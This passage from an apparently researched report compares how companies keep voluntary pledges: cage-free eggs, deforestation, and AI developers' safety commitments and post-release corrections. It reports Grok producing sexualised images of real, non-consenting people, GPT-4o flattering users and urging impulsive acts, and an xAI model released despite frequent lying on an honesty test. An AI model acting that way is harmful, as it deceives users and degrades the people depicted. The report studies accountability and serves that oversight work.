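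The campaigners have an interest in the result, but no obvious interest in exaggerating failure, because a high rate of kept pledges makes the remaining companies look isolated. The Humane League argues on *TELL CORPORATE EXECS*, its campaign page against six global brands, that most of the industry has moved on and that the six "have no excuse".

The 92% figure also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a large supermarket chain. A reader commenting on *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* suggested counting eggs or hens instead, because the figure would overstate progress if the companies that used the most eggs were less likely to have kept their pledges.

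It also excludes pledges due in 2025, when several large companies missed their deadlines. The American supermarket chain Kroger was one of them, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*. *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (Ohlemeier, 2026) describes The Humane League's 2026 review of American food manufacturers. Hershey, Danone and Campbell's had fulfilled their pledges, while Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods had missed the 2025 deadline, removed their policies and stopped reporting. The Humane League puts companies that don't report on its list of offenders, so food companies gain less by staying silent than did the companies whose emission targets vanished.

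The record is worst in Asia. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaigners' press release, lists ten international companies that promised to use only cage-free eggs worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia by early November 2026. Food Processing had listed Unilever among the companies that campaigners praised in 2025, but Unilever has said it will end its global commitment. It reports 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania, from 2023, is 7%. Kraft Heinz now promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe, and Sodexo's deadline is as late as 2035 in countries where supply is still developing.

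The companies mostly blame supply. Kraft Heinz says it will keep watching the "availability and affordability" of cage-free eggs elsewhere, and the bakery company Grupo Bimbo cites the "operational feasibility" of its original timetable. The campaigners acknowledge the difficulty, and some work with Asian farmers to increase supply. *Company Perspectives On Cage-Free Egg Commitments In China* (Mukha, 2026) reports that most businesses in China that promised cage-free eggs by 2025 have not kept that promise.

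### Deforestation

The environmental group Global Canopy publishes the Forest 500, an annual assessment of the 500 companies with the most influence on deforestation through products such as beef, soy, palm oil and timber. Nearly half of these companies had made at least one commitment to eliminate deforestation by 2025, according to the news site Rinnovabili. In its 2026 report, Global Canopy concludes that the high-profile 2025 targets "have now been missed".

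The report classes 19 of the 500 companies (4%) as leaders, up from 16 the year before. Another 63% had taken partial action and 33% were laggards, according to Altiorem's summary, *Data shows regulation drives action* (2026). The 4% is not comparable with the 92% for eggs, because a leader has to perform well on every commodity it handles and the 500 include companies that never made any pledge.

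In the previous year's report, according to Rinnovabili, 40 of 500 companies (8%) said that more than half of their volumes were free of deforestation and similar land clearance. Even if all 40 were among the 250 or so with a 2025 pledge, they would make up only about one in six of the companies that had pledged. That is a rough upper limit on the share that kept their pledges. The true share could be higher if companies had clean supplies they did not report, or had promised to clean up only a commodity they bought in small amounts. It could also be much lower, because a company whose supply is just over half clean has not kept a promise to eliminate deforestation.

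Some companies also withdrew or weakened their pledges. Mongabay's *EUDR is starting to steer company actions despite slow progress* (2026) reports that 14 companies backtracked on earlier commitments in 2025, while 24 had never published one. Mongabay's *Corporate giants fall short on forest protection commitments* (2025) named the meatpacker JBS among the companies backtracking.

### What the kept pledges have in common

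The egg pledges allow the most direct comparison because the same companies made the same promise in different parts of the world. The hotel group IHG reports that 99.2% of its American hotels met its cage-free commitment in 2025, compared with 0% in Greater China. Marriott reports that cage-free eggs made up 90.8% of egg spending at the properties it manages in the United States and 59.1% at those in Greater China. The supply and price of cage-free eggs probably explain much of these gaps, which the companies' policies and deadlines can't explain. Companies operating in the United States also face state laws and more established campaigns.

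It's less clear whether companies miss ambitious targets more often. Jiang and colleagues found no link between how ambitious an emission target was and whether it failed. However, *What Drives Companies' Progress* (Bolay, 2024) found that companies with more ambitious targets made less progress, except where the Science Based Targets initiative, an outside body, had approved the targets. Outside approval may improve a company's behaviour, or companies that already intend to act may be more likely to seek it.

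Egg pledges are also simpler to carry out and check than deforestation pledges. A buyer can order cage-free eggs, and an inspector can see whether a farm has cages, but a company that promises to avoid deforestation may have to trace soy or beef through several traders to the land it came from. More companies now have systems for doing this, and 45 of the 500 cite a forthcoming European Union law as a reason, according to Global Canopy's *Data points to EU forest law spurring action on key supply chains* (2026).

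A deadline makes failure easier to establish, as the open-ended buyback plans show, but many companies with emission and deforestation targets still let their deadlines pass. Public tracking has not been enough either. Global Canopy has published 12 assessments naming companies, and most of those companies still take only partial action or none. The egg campaigners combine tracking with direct pressure. The Humane League's page lets visitors send a message to the executives of the six brands it accuses of backing out.

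Press attention may also help, though the evidence is correlational. Jiang and colleagues found higher success rates among companies whose emissions received more media coverage. In countries with more press freedom, companies were less likely to fail or to let a target vanish. However, mandatory environmental disclosure correlated with a lower success rate, because companies in countries that require it let more of their targets vanish. One explanation the researchers offer is that companies under pressure lose less by dropping a target than by missing it. Another is that companies elsewhere report their successes less accurately.

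AI developers can also drop a promise instead of failing to keep it, and the deforestation record suggests that watchdogs won't prevent this just by tracking policy changes. Altman's assurance of "plenty of notice" before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o was weak in a different way because it set no minimum period, so the company and its users could disagree about how much notice was enough.

### Promises companies would have met anyway

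A high success rate does not prove that pledges change what companies do, because companies choose what to promise. An AI developer that promised only the tests it already ran could have a perfect record without changing anything. The companies with 2020 emission targets had a higher market value and a better environmental record than others that reported to CDP, so some might have made the same cuts without a target. Laws may also explain some of the success of egg pledges. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* notes that the European Union banned conventional battery cages from 2012, though it still allows larger "enriched" cages, and that ten American states have banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens.

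Researchers can separate the effect of a pledge from the type of company that makes it by comparing companies that pledged with similar ones that did not, as they have done for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In *Corporate Net Zero Targets*, Dietz and Hastreiter (2026) take up the same problem for pledges to reach net zero emissions by mid-century. They describe these pledges as requiring deep cuts over long periods, sometimes in emissions outside a company's direct control. Such cuts are much harder to make than the average 24% cut that companies had promised for 2020.

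The companies making pledges have changed too. Jiang and colleagues found that companies that set emission targets later tended to have worse environmental records, possibly because they had seen that nobody was held to account. Because of both changes, the 2020 success rate probably overstates how often companies will meet their 2030 and 2050 targets.

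## Have AI companies kept the pledges they made to governments?

Between July 2023 and May 2024, AI companies signed three joint voluntary pledges: one with the White House, one at a security conference in Munich, and one with the British and South Korean governments at a summit in Seoul. Many of the promises concerned testing and security before release, but each pledge also included duties that continue after release. Outside groups have checked all three. Researchers found public evidence that the White House signatories had done about half of what they promised. The Munich signatories reported on about two-thirds of their commitments, though outsiders often couldn't verify these reports. Of the 16 companies that first signed in Seoul, ten had published a safety framework by December 2025, and some of those ten have since reinterpreted or rewritten parts of theirs.

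### The White House commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made eight commitments to the Biden administration. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The commitments included attacking models to find their weaknesses ("red-teaming"), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and publishing each model's limitations. The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force.

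Wang and colleagues broke the text into 30 yes/no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, which produced 480 scores. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored all the items separately and agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording caused many of the disagreements. One commitment, for example, included "protecting children" but did not specify what a company had to do.

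The average score was 54% in the paper's abstract and 53.3% in its results section. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest at 13.3%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run a copy of the model. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The paper again gives two averages, 17% and 22.9%, but only the lower one fits its scores for individual companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, and Amazon and Google must have met just one each, for a total of eight points out of 48, or about 17%.

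Wang and colleagues gave a zero both to companies that had done nothing and to companies that had done the work but published nothing about it, so a zero does not show that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The researchers accept this, but point out that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without helping thieves.

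Most of the zeros therefore belong under "unverifiable". The scoring was also generous in places. Eight companies that made no audio or image models received full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images, because they had nothing to label. Leaving out those 32 scores lowers the average to about 50%. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct undermined them. Meta, for example, earned the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

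Companies sometimes judged themselves more generously than Wang and colleagues did. Salesforce cited its programme of rewards for reporting security flaws, but did not specify that the programme covered its AI systems, so it got no point. Rewarding outside reports is one of the closest parts of the pledge to a post-deployment commitment, because outsiders can keep finding flaws for as long as a model is in use. Companies scored an average of 34.4% on that commitment, and eight scored zero. All 16 companies, however, published information about what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market incentives.

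The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of large developers, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The July 2023 signatories also did better than those who joined in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the July group's existing business better. If so, those companies' high scores partly reflect what they would have done anyway.

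The smaller companies have a reasonable defence, because the same text applied both to businesses that train large models and to those that mostly use other companies' models and may have few weights of their own to protect. The pledge also covered only future models more powerful than those already available. In September 2023 the White House relaxed this condition to cover models more powerful than each signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model without establishing that it met the condition.

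The average is close to the 50% to 65% found in the environmental audits, but the two aren't comparable because the environmental researchers mostly inspected sites, while Wang and colleagues could see only what the companies had chosen to publish.

### The Munich election accord

In February 2024, 27 AI companies and social media platforms, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok, signed an accord on deceptive AI content in elections at the Munich Security Conference. Their eight commitments included detecting such content on their platforms, responding to it, educating the public and being open about their policies. The main affected stakeholders were voters, who could encounter a fake recording of a candidate without using an AI product.

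A year later, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, published *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), which compared the signatories' reports with their commitments. It used what companies had reported on three occasions: in reply to a letter from Senator Mark Warner in May 2024, in a progress update on the accord's website that September, and in reply to the center's own request in December. About 85% of the companies gave Warner some information, but fewer than half reported on either of the other occasions.

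On average, companies addressed 66.4% of the eight commitments across the three opportunities. This figure doesn't measure how many they kept, because a company could address a commitment without giving much detail. For example, the social media platform X told Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", but described no specific mechanism.

The reviewers took every claim at face value. They rated each commitment as met, partially met or not met according to how fully and specifically the company described its work. Google's efforts to educate the public received two different ratings because Google described them in more detail in one document than in the other. Its website update mentioned support for media literacy in general terms and was rated "partially met", while its letter to Warner listed election information panels and a €25 million contribution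 and was rated "met".

According to the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings went to companies that had submitted no report. The rest went to companies whose reports had skipped a commitment. For example, Anthropic's letter to Warner covered seven of the eight commitments but left out public education, so that commitment was rated "not met".

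A company's silence is stronger evidence of a broken promise here than under the White House pledge, because openness was one of the eight commitments the Munich signatories made. It still isn't conclusive, since the reviewers considered only what companies submitted and the web pages they linked to, and a company might have informed the public elsewhere.

The accord gave outsiders no right to audit what companies said and set no common measures of progress. The Brennan Center acknowledges that nobody has directly shown that AI-made falsehoods swung a major election in 2024. That is reassuring about the elections, but it doesn't establish whether the companies kept their promises.

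### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul pledge of May 2024 is easier to check because it set a deadline for publishing a document. Sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before a summit in France in February 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived in AGORA, also commits them to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and report publicly on how they carry out the commitments. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

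METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists which companies have published a framework. The table shows where the original 16 stood in December 2025.

| Status | Companies |
|---|---|
| Published a safety framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI |
| Published something narrower | IBM (a summary of its existing AI governance), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on devices) |
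| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

Some companies had little left to do when they made the pledge. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, and says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within a few months. Others missed the deadline of 10 February 2025. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten of the 16 companies had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave six companies an F and gave Anthropic the highest grade, a B-.

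xAI released a draft in February 2025 that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, then a fuller version in August. That is the late publication already counted as "kept late". Mistral and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai, had still published nothing when the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) closed its evidence in June 2026, almost 16 months after the deadline. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises developers of open models, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a fair criticism of the grades, but Mistral had promised to publish a framework regardless of how it distributed its models.

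Some published frameworks lacked elements that the Seoul text asked for. In December 2025, METR compared 12 frameworks, including two from companies outside the original 16 signatories. Nine defined thresholds for dangerous capabilities, nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight set conditions for halting development. Cohere's framework had none of the three. All 12 included provisions for revising the framework.

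There is less evidence on whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The Future of Life Institute lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented" and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress. It attributes Anthropic's status to the company's own survey answers, and says it can't independently verify what companies tell it. The best-documented tests are therefore cases where a company released a model that seemed to trigger one of the company's own rules.

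### Reading a rule narrowly

*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) covers the dispute over whether OpenAI owed extra safeguards for its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken both its own framework and SB 53, a California law that requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance".

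OpenAI read its framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, and it maintained that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It based its judgment of the model on indirect tests and the opinion of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group.

The Midas Project disputed both points. It noted that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. A high score on those benchmarks doesn't prove that a model has the autonomy OpenAI had in mind, but it makes it harder to assume that the model lacks it. Under OpenAI's reading, the safeguards depend on an ability that the company has no definitive way to measure.

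The timing also weakens OpenAI's case. The company used the system card published with the model to explain what it had meant, but The Midas Project argued that it should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release. According to the Future of Life Institute, the April 2025 version of the framework was still the latest in June 2026, so the disputed wording had apparently stayed in place for about four months after the argument began.

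Outsiders still have no ruling to rely on. The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February 2026 that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. "Reinterpreted" therefore remains the right label, although critics have the stronger argument about when OpenAI should have explained its interpretation.

xAI's case involved a number, which should have left less room for argument. According to Gallagher, the framework that xAI published in August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a MASK score of 71.9%. The company's reason was that it had designed the model for coding, so the threshold did not apply. Gallagher counters that the risk of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models often do.

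It is debatable how firmly xAI had committed itself. Its framework describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". METR counts the framework among those with conditions for halting a release, but the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a deployment decision and calls the thresholds effectively non-binding.

Even so, xAI's explanation is hard to accept. The company published the threshold only a week before releasing the model, when it must have known that it would soon release a coding model, and it could have included an exception for it. OpenAI could at least point to a sentence it considered ambiguous. If the threshold covered all of xAI's models, as Gallagher's account implies, xAI broke its promise.

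### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic changed the text of its commitment instead of arguing about what it meant. Its Responsible Scaling Policy set AI Safety Levels, which required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, the company had to introduce stronger protections against misuse and theft. According to an early version quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Version 3.0 ended that commitment on 24 February 2026.

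Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests were less conclusive than it had expected, so it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. And the safeguards for the highest levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. On this last point, Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic added that it could have defined the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's purpose.

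Holden Karnofsky, who led the redrafting, gives his own reasons for the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, presenting it mainly as a correction of design flaws. He believes the old policy made Anthropic's defences against people seeking help with chemical and biological weapons stronger than they would otherwise have been. But the policy's next level would probably have required protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky sees no plausible way to achieve such protection in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or doing something equally drastic.

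Karnofsky also argues that the commitment distorted the company's judgement, because staff have a strong incentive not to find a dangerous capability if finding it would force a ruinous pause. In a passage that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky describes "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not think that Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

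Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, put more weight on competition. He told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without action from regulators.

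The two explanations overlap, because Karnofsky also thinks it would be unwise for Anthropic to stop while others continued. But they would justify different changes. If the trigger was badly designed, Anthropic could have changed it and kept the commitment to pause. Only the argument about competitors, or Karnofsky's broader view that a pause would be wrong in many situations, supports giving up the unilateral commitment altogether.

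Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also commits the company to new duties, including regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review of them. The reports must address any gap between Anthropic's safeguards and its recommendations for the industry. Outsiders can check more of this policy than of the old one, but it protects them less if a dangerous model is developed before the safeguards are ready.

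### The document that the law covers

Anthropic could make this change without altering the document it uses to comply with California's SB 53, because it had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before the law took effect in January 2026. Gallagher argues that this left the company legally bound by a vague document but not by its detailed commitments.

Anthropic has a reason for keeping two documents: readers of a single text might have confused two different levels of harm. The compliance framework uses a legal definition of severe harm that includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. The Responsible Scaling Policy uses "catastrophic risk" for more extreme outcomes, such as threats to human survival.

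Gallagher's claim that the compliance framework attaches no binding mitigations to its risk tiers may also be overstated. The Future of Life Institute describes thresholds tied to required safety arguments, and tiers for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons with required mitigations. Still, Anthropic decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Its older commitment to pause was more demanding, but Anthropic had kept it out of the document that the state can enforce.

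### Weaker promises to pause

Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, and the July 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had done the same. For that edition, seven outside experts reviewed nine companies on 37 indicators.

Anthropic replaced its commitment to pause with a promise to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do. OpenAI's 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements in response to competitors. One reviewer judged that Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had also backtracked. The criticism extended to the whole industry, because if each company may relax its rules when a rival has weaker ones, the least careful developer can end up setting the standard for everyone.

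These are expert judgements, not findings that a company reached a threshold and continued development. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for stronger action on AI risk, and Axios notes that several of the institute's reviewers share that concern. But the companies' own texts support the central point. In December 2025, METR still found conditions for halting development in all four companies' frameworks, including OpenAI's 2025 version, so a framework can contain a promise to stop along with terms that allow the company not to.

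In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive also expressed support. According to the institute, each position depended on several companies in several countries stopping at the same time under verifiable terms. No company offered to stop first. Such a promise doesn't take effect until competitors and governments act, so outsiders may never see whether a company would keep it.

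### When revision becomes a breach

Revising a framework does not in itself breach the Seoul commitments. Under the text archived by AGORA, signatories' approaches "may evolve", as long as the companies publicly explain the changes and their reasons.

It is less clear whether a company may drop the promise to stop. The clause allows changes to the approaches set out in eight numbered paragraphs, one of which contains that promise. Read literally, the clause lets a company drop the promise if it explains why. On a narrower reading, a company may change how it keeps risks below its thresholds, but must still stop if it can't keep them there. The narrower reading fits the purpose of the pledge better, since a promise to stop in extreme circumstances means little if a company can cancel it when those circumstances approach. Neither reading makes the promise depend on what competitors do, because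 the text contains no such condition.

Timing matters most in deciding whether a company has broken its word. A company that changes a rule after triggering it has already failed to do what it promised, however good its reasons. Anthropic said it was changing its policy before reaching the levels that would require safeguards it thought unachievable. There is no clear evidence that it was required to pause and failed to, so the change did not breach the old policy. OpenAI explained how it interpreted its rule when the rule mattered, and xAI made an exception for a model that had already exceeded the company's published limit.

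A company can revise a promise early enough to avoid breaking it and still defeat its purpose. A commitment to pause barely constrains a company until it nears the threshold, and Anthropic withdrew its commitment once its leaders thought they might reach the next threshold within two years. Companies that let their emission targets disappear had been behind schedule more often than those that met theirs. This is one reason to treat an early withdrawal as evidence about whether the company expected to keep its promise.

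A company's reasons for revising a policy are more convincing when it could not have known them at the start. Anthropic did learn about the limits of testing. For example, it supported a long laboratory trial on biological risk, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time such studies finished. But it could have foreseen the pressure of competition, because when METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, it warned that cautious developers might slow down while others rushed ahead. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, whom Gallagher cites, predicted that companies would discard these policies once they became inconvenient.

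In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky points out that Anthropic's policy always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. This is a good defence against the charge of deception, though he accepts that the company let people get a different impression. But under METR's 2023 proposal, a company that carried on because of its competitors was supposed to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks this language was too strong, since a company may be unable to show either that the risk is low or that it is high.

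Anthropic explained the change but gave no advance notice of it. It published its reasons, a new policy and a log of changes, whereas the companies whose emission targets disappeared stopped reporting on them. But Anthropic announced version 3.0 on the day it took effect. Karnofsky had been pressing for the change for about a year, so the company had time to publish a draft and hear objections from people who had relied on the old commitment.

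If a company continues to build a model that it would once have paused, it gets the commercial benefit, while the public carries much of the risk. The person who receives an ordinary promise can agree to release the person who made it, but Anthropic released itself. The Seoul text calls for companies to set their thresholds with input from "trusted actors", including home governments where appropriate, but it gives nobody outside the company a veto over later changes.

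Karnofsky is right that a bad rule can endanger the public too. If the old commitment put pressure on staff to underestimate what their models could do, keeping it might have been worse than replacing it. That is a strong argument for allowing revisions, but not for leaving the decision entirely to the company that benefits. A company could publish its proposed change, explain what it has learned, and keep the old rule in force for a fixed period while outsiders respond. An emergency exception could cover rules that have become dangerous to follow.

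By these standards, Anthropic's revision was legitimate but self-interested, and the company gave good public reasons but too little notice. OpenAI's dispute remains unresolved, and xAI's release is the strongest candidate for a breach. Anthropic's new promises need the same scrutiny, and they may soon change. The company issued four further versions of its policy between April and July 2026, so anyone who checks a risk report must first find out which version applied when the report was due.

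## Do AI developers re-check and correct released systems as promised?

AI developers can correct a released system within days when its faults are publicly visible. It is much harder to tell whether they re-evaluate systems as promised, because that work happens inside the company. Three cases from 2025 and 2026 show the difference: the sexualised images that xAI's Grok made of real people, an update that led OpenAI's GPT-4o to flatter its users, and an update to Google's Gemini that sharply raised its test scores. All three attracted criticism at the time, so they can't show how often developers keep promises that get no public attention.

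### Grok's images of real people

Grok answers public posts on X, Elon Musk's social network, from its own account. Around the end of 2025, users had it edit photographs of women, and some children, to show them in bikinis or underwear. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* cites an analysis that put the output at up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in late December. A press article in the record of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) reports an estimate of more than three million sexual images, including more than 23,000 of children. The organisation that made the estimate extrapolated it from a random sample and counted images of people in swimwear or underwear as sexual, so not all of them were nudes.

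X first limited image editing to paying users. On 14 January 2026, it announced measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing images of real people in revealing clothing, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The measures applied to everyone on X, including paying users. X also announced further restrictions in places where such images are illegal, but did not say which places.

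Some officials eased their stance as soon as they heard the announcement. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, called it "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on Grok. The European Commission said it would assess the changes, and on 26 January it announced an investigation into X.

Nine reporters tested the restrictions for Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*. They were six men and three women in the United States and Britain, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*, which reported the findings. The reporters uploaded photographs of themselves and one another, fully clothed, and asked Grok to show the subjects in sexually provocative or humiliating poses.

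| Dates (2026) | Prompts | Prompts that produced sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 cases from the first round, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. A London reporter told Grok that the colleague in one photograph had been abused as a child and did not consent, and Grok produced two images of the man in a small bikini, covered in oil. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama all refused when the reporters tried identical or nearly identical prompts.

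Grok's public account, however, no longer produced as many sexualised images as before. X and xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions, and xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies".

Whether the company kept its promise depends on what "the Grok account" meant. If it meant only the account that answers public posts, the company did much of what it had announced. Bloomberg Law understood the announcement more broadly, as disabling people's ability to make sexualised images of real people with Grok. The company plainly didn't do that, because Grok still made such images when asked privately. The promise about illegal images also counts against the company. A lawyer told Reuters that people in Britain who create nonconsensual sexualised images can face prosecution, yet Grok made them for a reporter in London. xAI could reply that Britain was not on its unpublished list, or that these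 particular images were legal there. "Partly kept" is the best label, because the company fixed the public posts but people could still make the images in other ways.

The first round of tests began on the day of the announcement, so a few images may have been made before the measures took full effect, but that doesn't explain the 29 made two weeks later.

Other checks support the Reuters findings less directly. *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, by Desmarais, reports that the non-profit AI Forensics analysed 2,000 Grok conversations on 19 January and found that an "overwhelming" majority depicted nudity or sexual activity. But that majority doesn't separate real people from invented ones, and Grok had a "spicy mode" for adult content. AI Forensics also found that users could get round the restrictions through Grok's website or its image tool, Grok Imagine. Grok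 refused a request from Desmarais's outlet, Euronews, on 20 January. A single refusal is weak evidence of a fix, since about a third of the prompts in Reuters' second round also failed to produce a sexualised image.

In June, the magazine WIRED found dozens of sexualised deepfakes of celebrities and an American congresswoman on Grok's website, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) reports that some of this material became unavailable after WIRED asked about it. This suggests that xAI had searched its own site less thoroughly than WIRED had. It doesn't prove that the January measures failed, because the images could date from before then.

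California's attorney general ordered X and Grok on 16 January to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images. InternetUA reports that Canada's privacy commissioner reached a preliminary conclusion that xAI may have broken federal law by not building in protections from the start, and had seen no evidence that the new restrictions worked. In July, xAI sued a man who had used Grok to make sexualised images of adults and children, according to *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). Two state attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies in November, and their central allegation is that Grok had a "spicy mode" built to produce nudity (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). If that is true, Grok was working as its developer intended, and later restrictions had to undo a design choice.

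### The update that flattered users

OpenAI was faster to correct a fault in GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it released an update that made the model sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

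OpenAI trains its models partly with reward signals, which are scores that make some kinds of answer more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's checks before release did not stop the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway and later called that decision "the wrong call".

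By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was fully released for only about four days.

OpenAI had not promised in advance to withdraw a flattering model, so the rollback was a correction but did not fulfil a commitment. On 2 May, the company made promises about how it would change its process.

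| What OpenAI said it would do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|
| Add tests for sycophancy before release | Scores, if OpenAI publishes them in system cards |
| Block launches over behaviour problems such as deception or personality | Little, unless OpenAI announces that it blocked a launch |
| Give more weight to expert testers' impressions | Nothing, since the decisions are internal |
| Improve its automated tests and user trials | Only the parts that OpenAI describes |
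| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | Release notes, but not the updates missing from them |

OpenAI also said it planned to use an extra trial phase for volunteers "in some cases", but it did not commit to doing so.

The clearest evidence of follow-through is for OpenAI's promise to test for sycophancy. Its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, reported sycophancy scores and compared them with GPT-4o's. The company kept this promise for at least one major launch, but a system card for a new model doesn't establish that it runs the same test on every smaller update of the kind it released in April 2025.

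The promise to block launches matters more, because the expert testers had already noticed a problem in April and OpenAI overruled them. The public also can't verify this promise, because if OpenAI now holds back a model when its testers are uneasy, outsiders see only a later release date or a different model. Anyone can read the release notes, but they wouldn't show an update that OpenAI failed to announce.

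### Google's Deep Think update

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), which was in force in early 2026, commits the company to a further risk assessment when a new version of a model has "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance", even if no fault has appeared. The framework covers severe risks such as help with weapons or cyberattacks.

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that follows several lines of reasoning at once. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning puzzles. eWeek's *Google Rolls Out Gemini 3 Deep Think to AI Ultra Users* reports that the previous Deep Think had scored 45.1% with the help of code. The score therefore nearly doubled, which is a material increase on any ordinary reading. Comparing the new version with the standard Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%, exaggerates what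 the update added.

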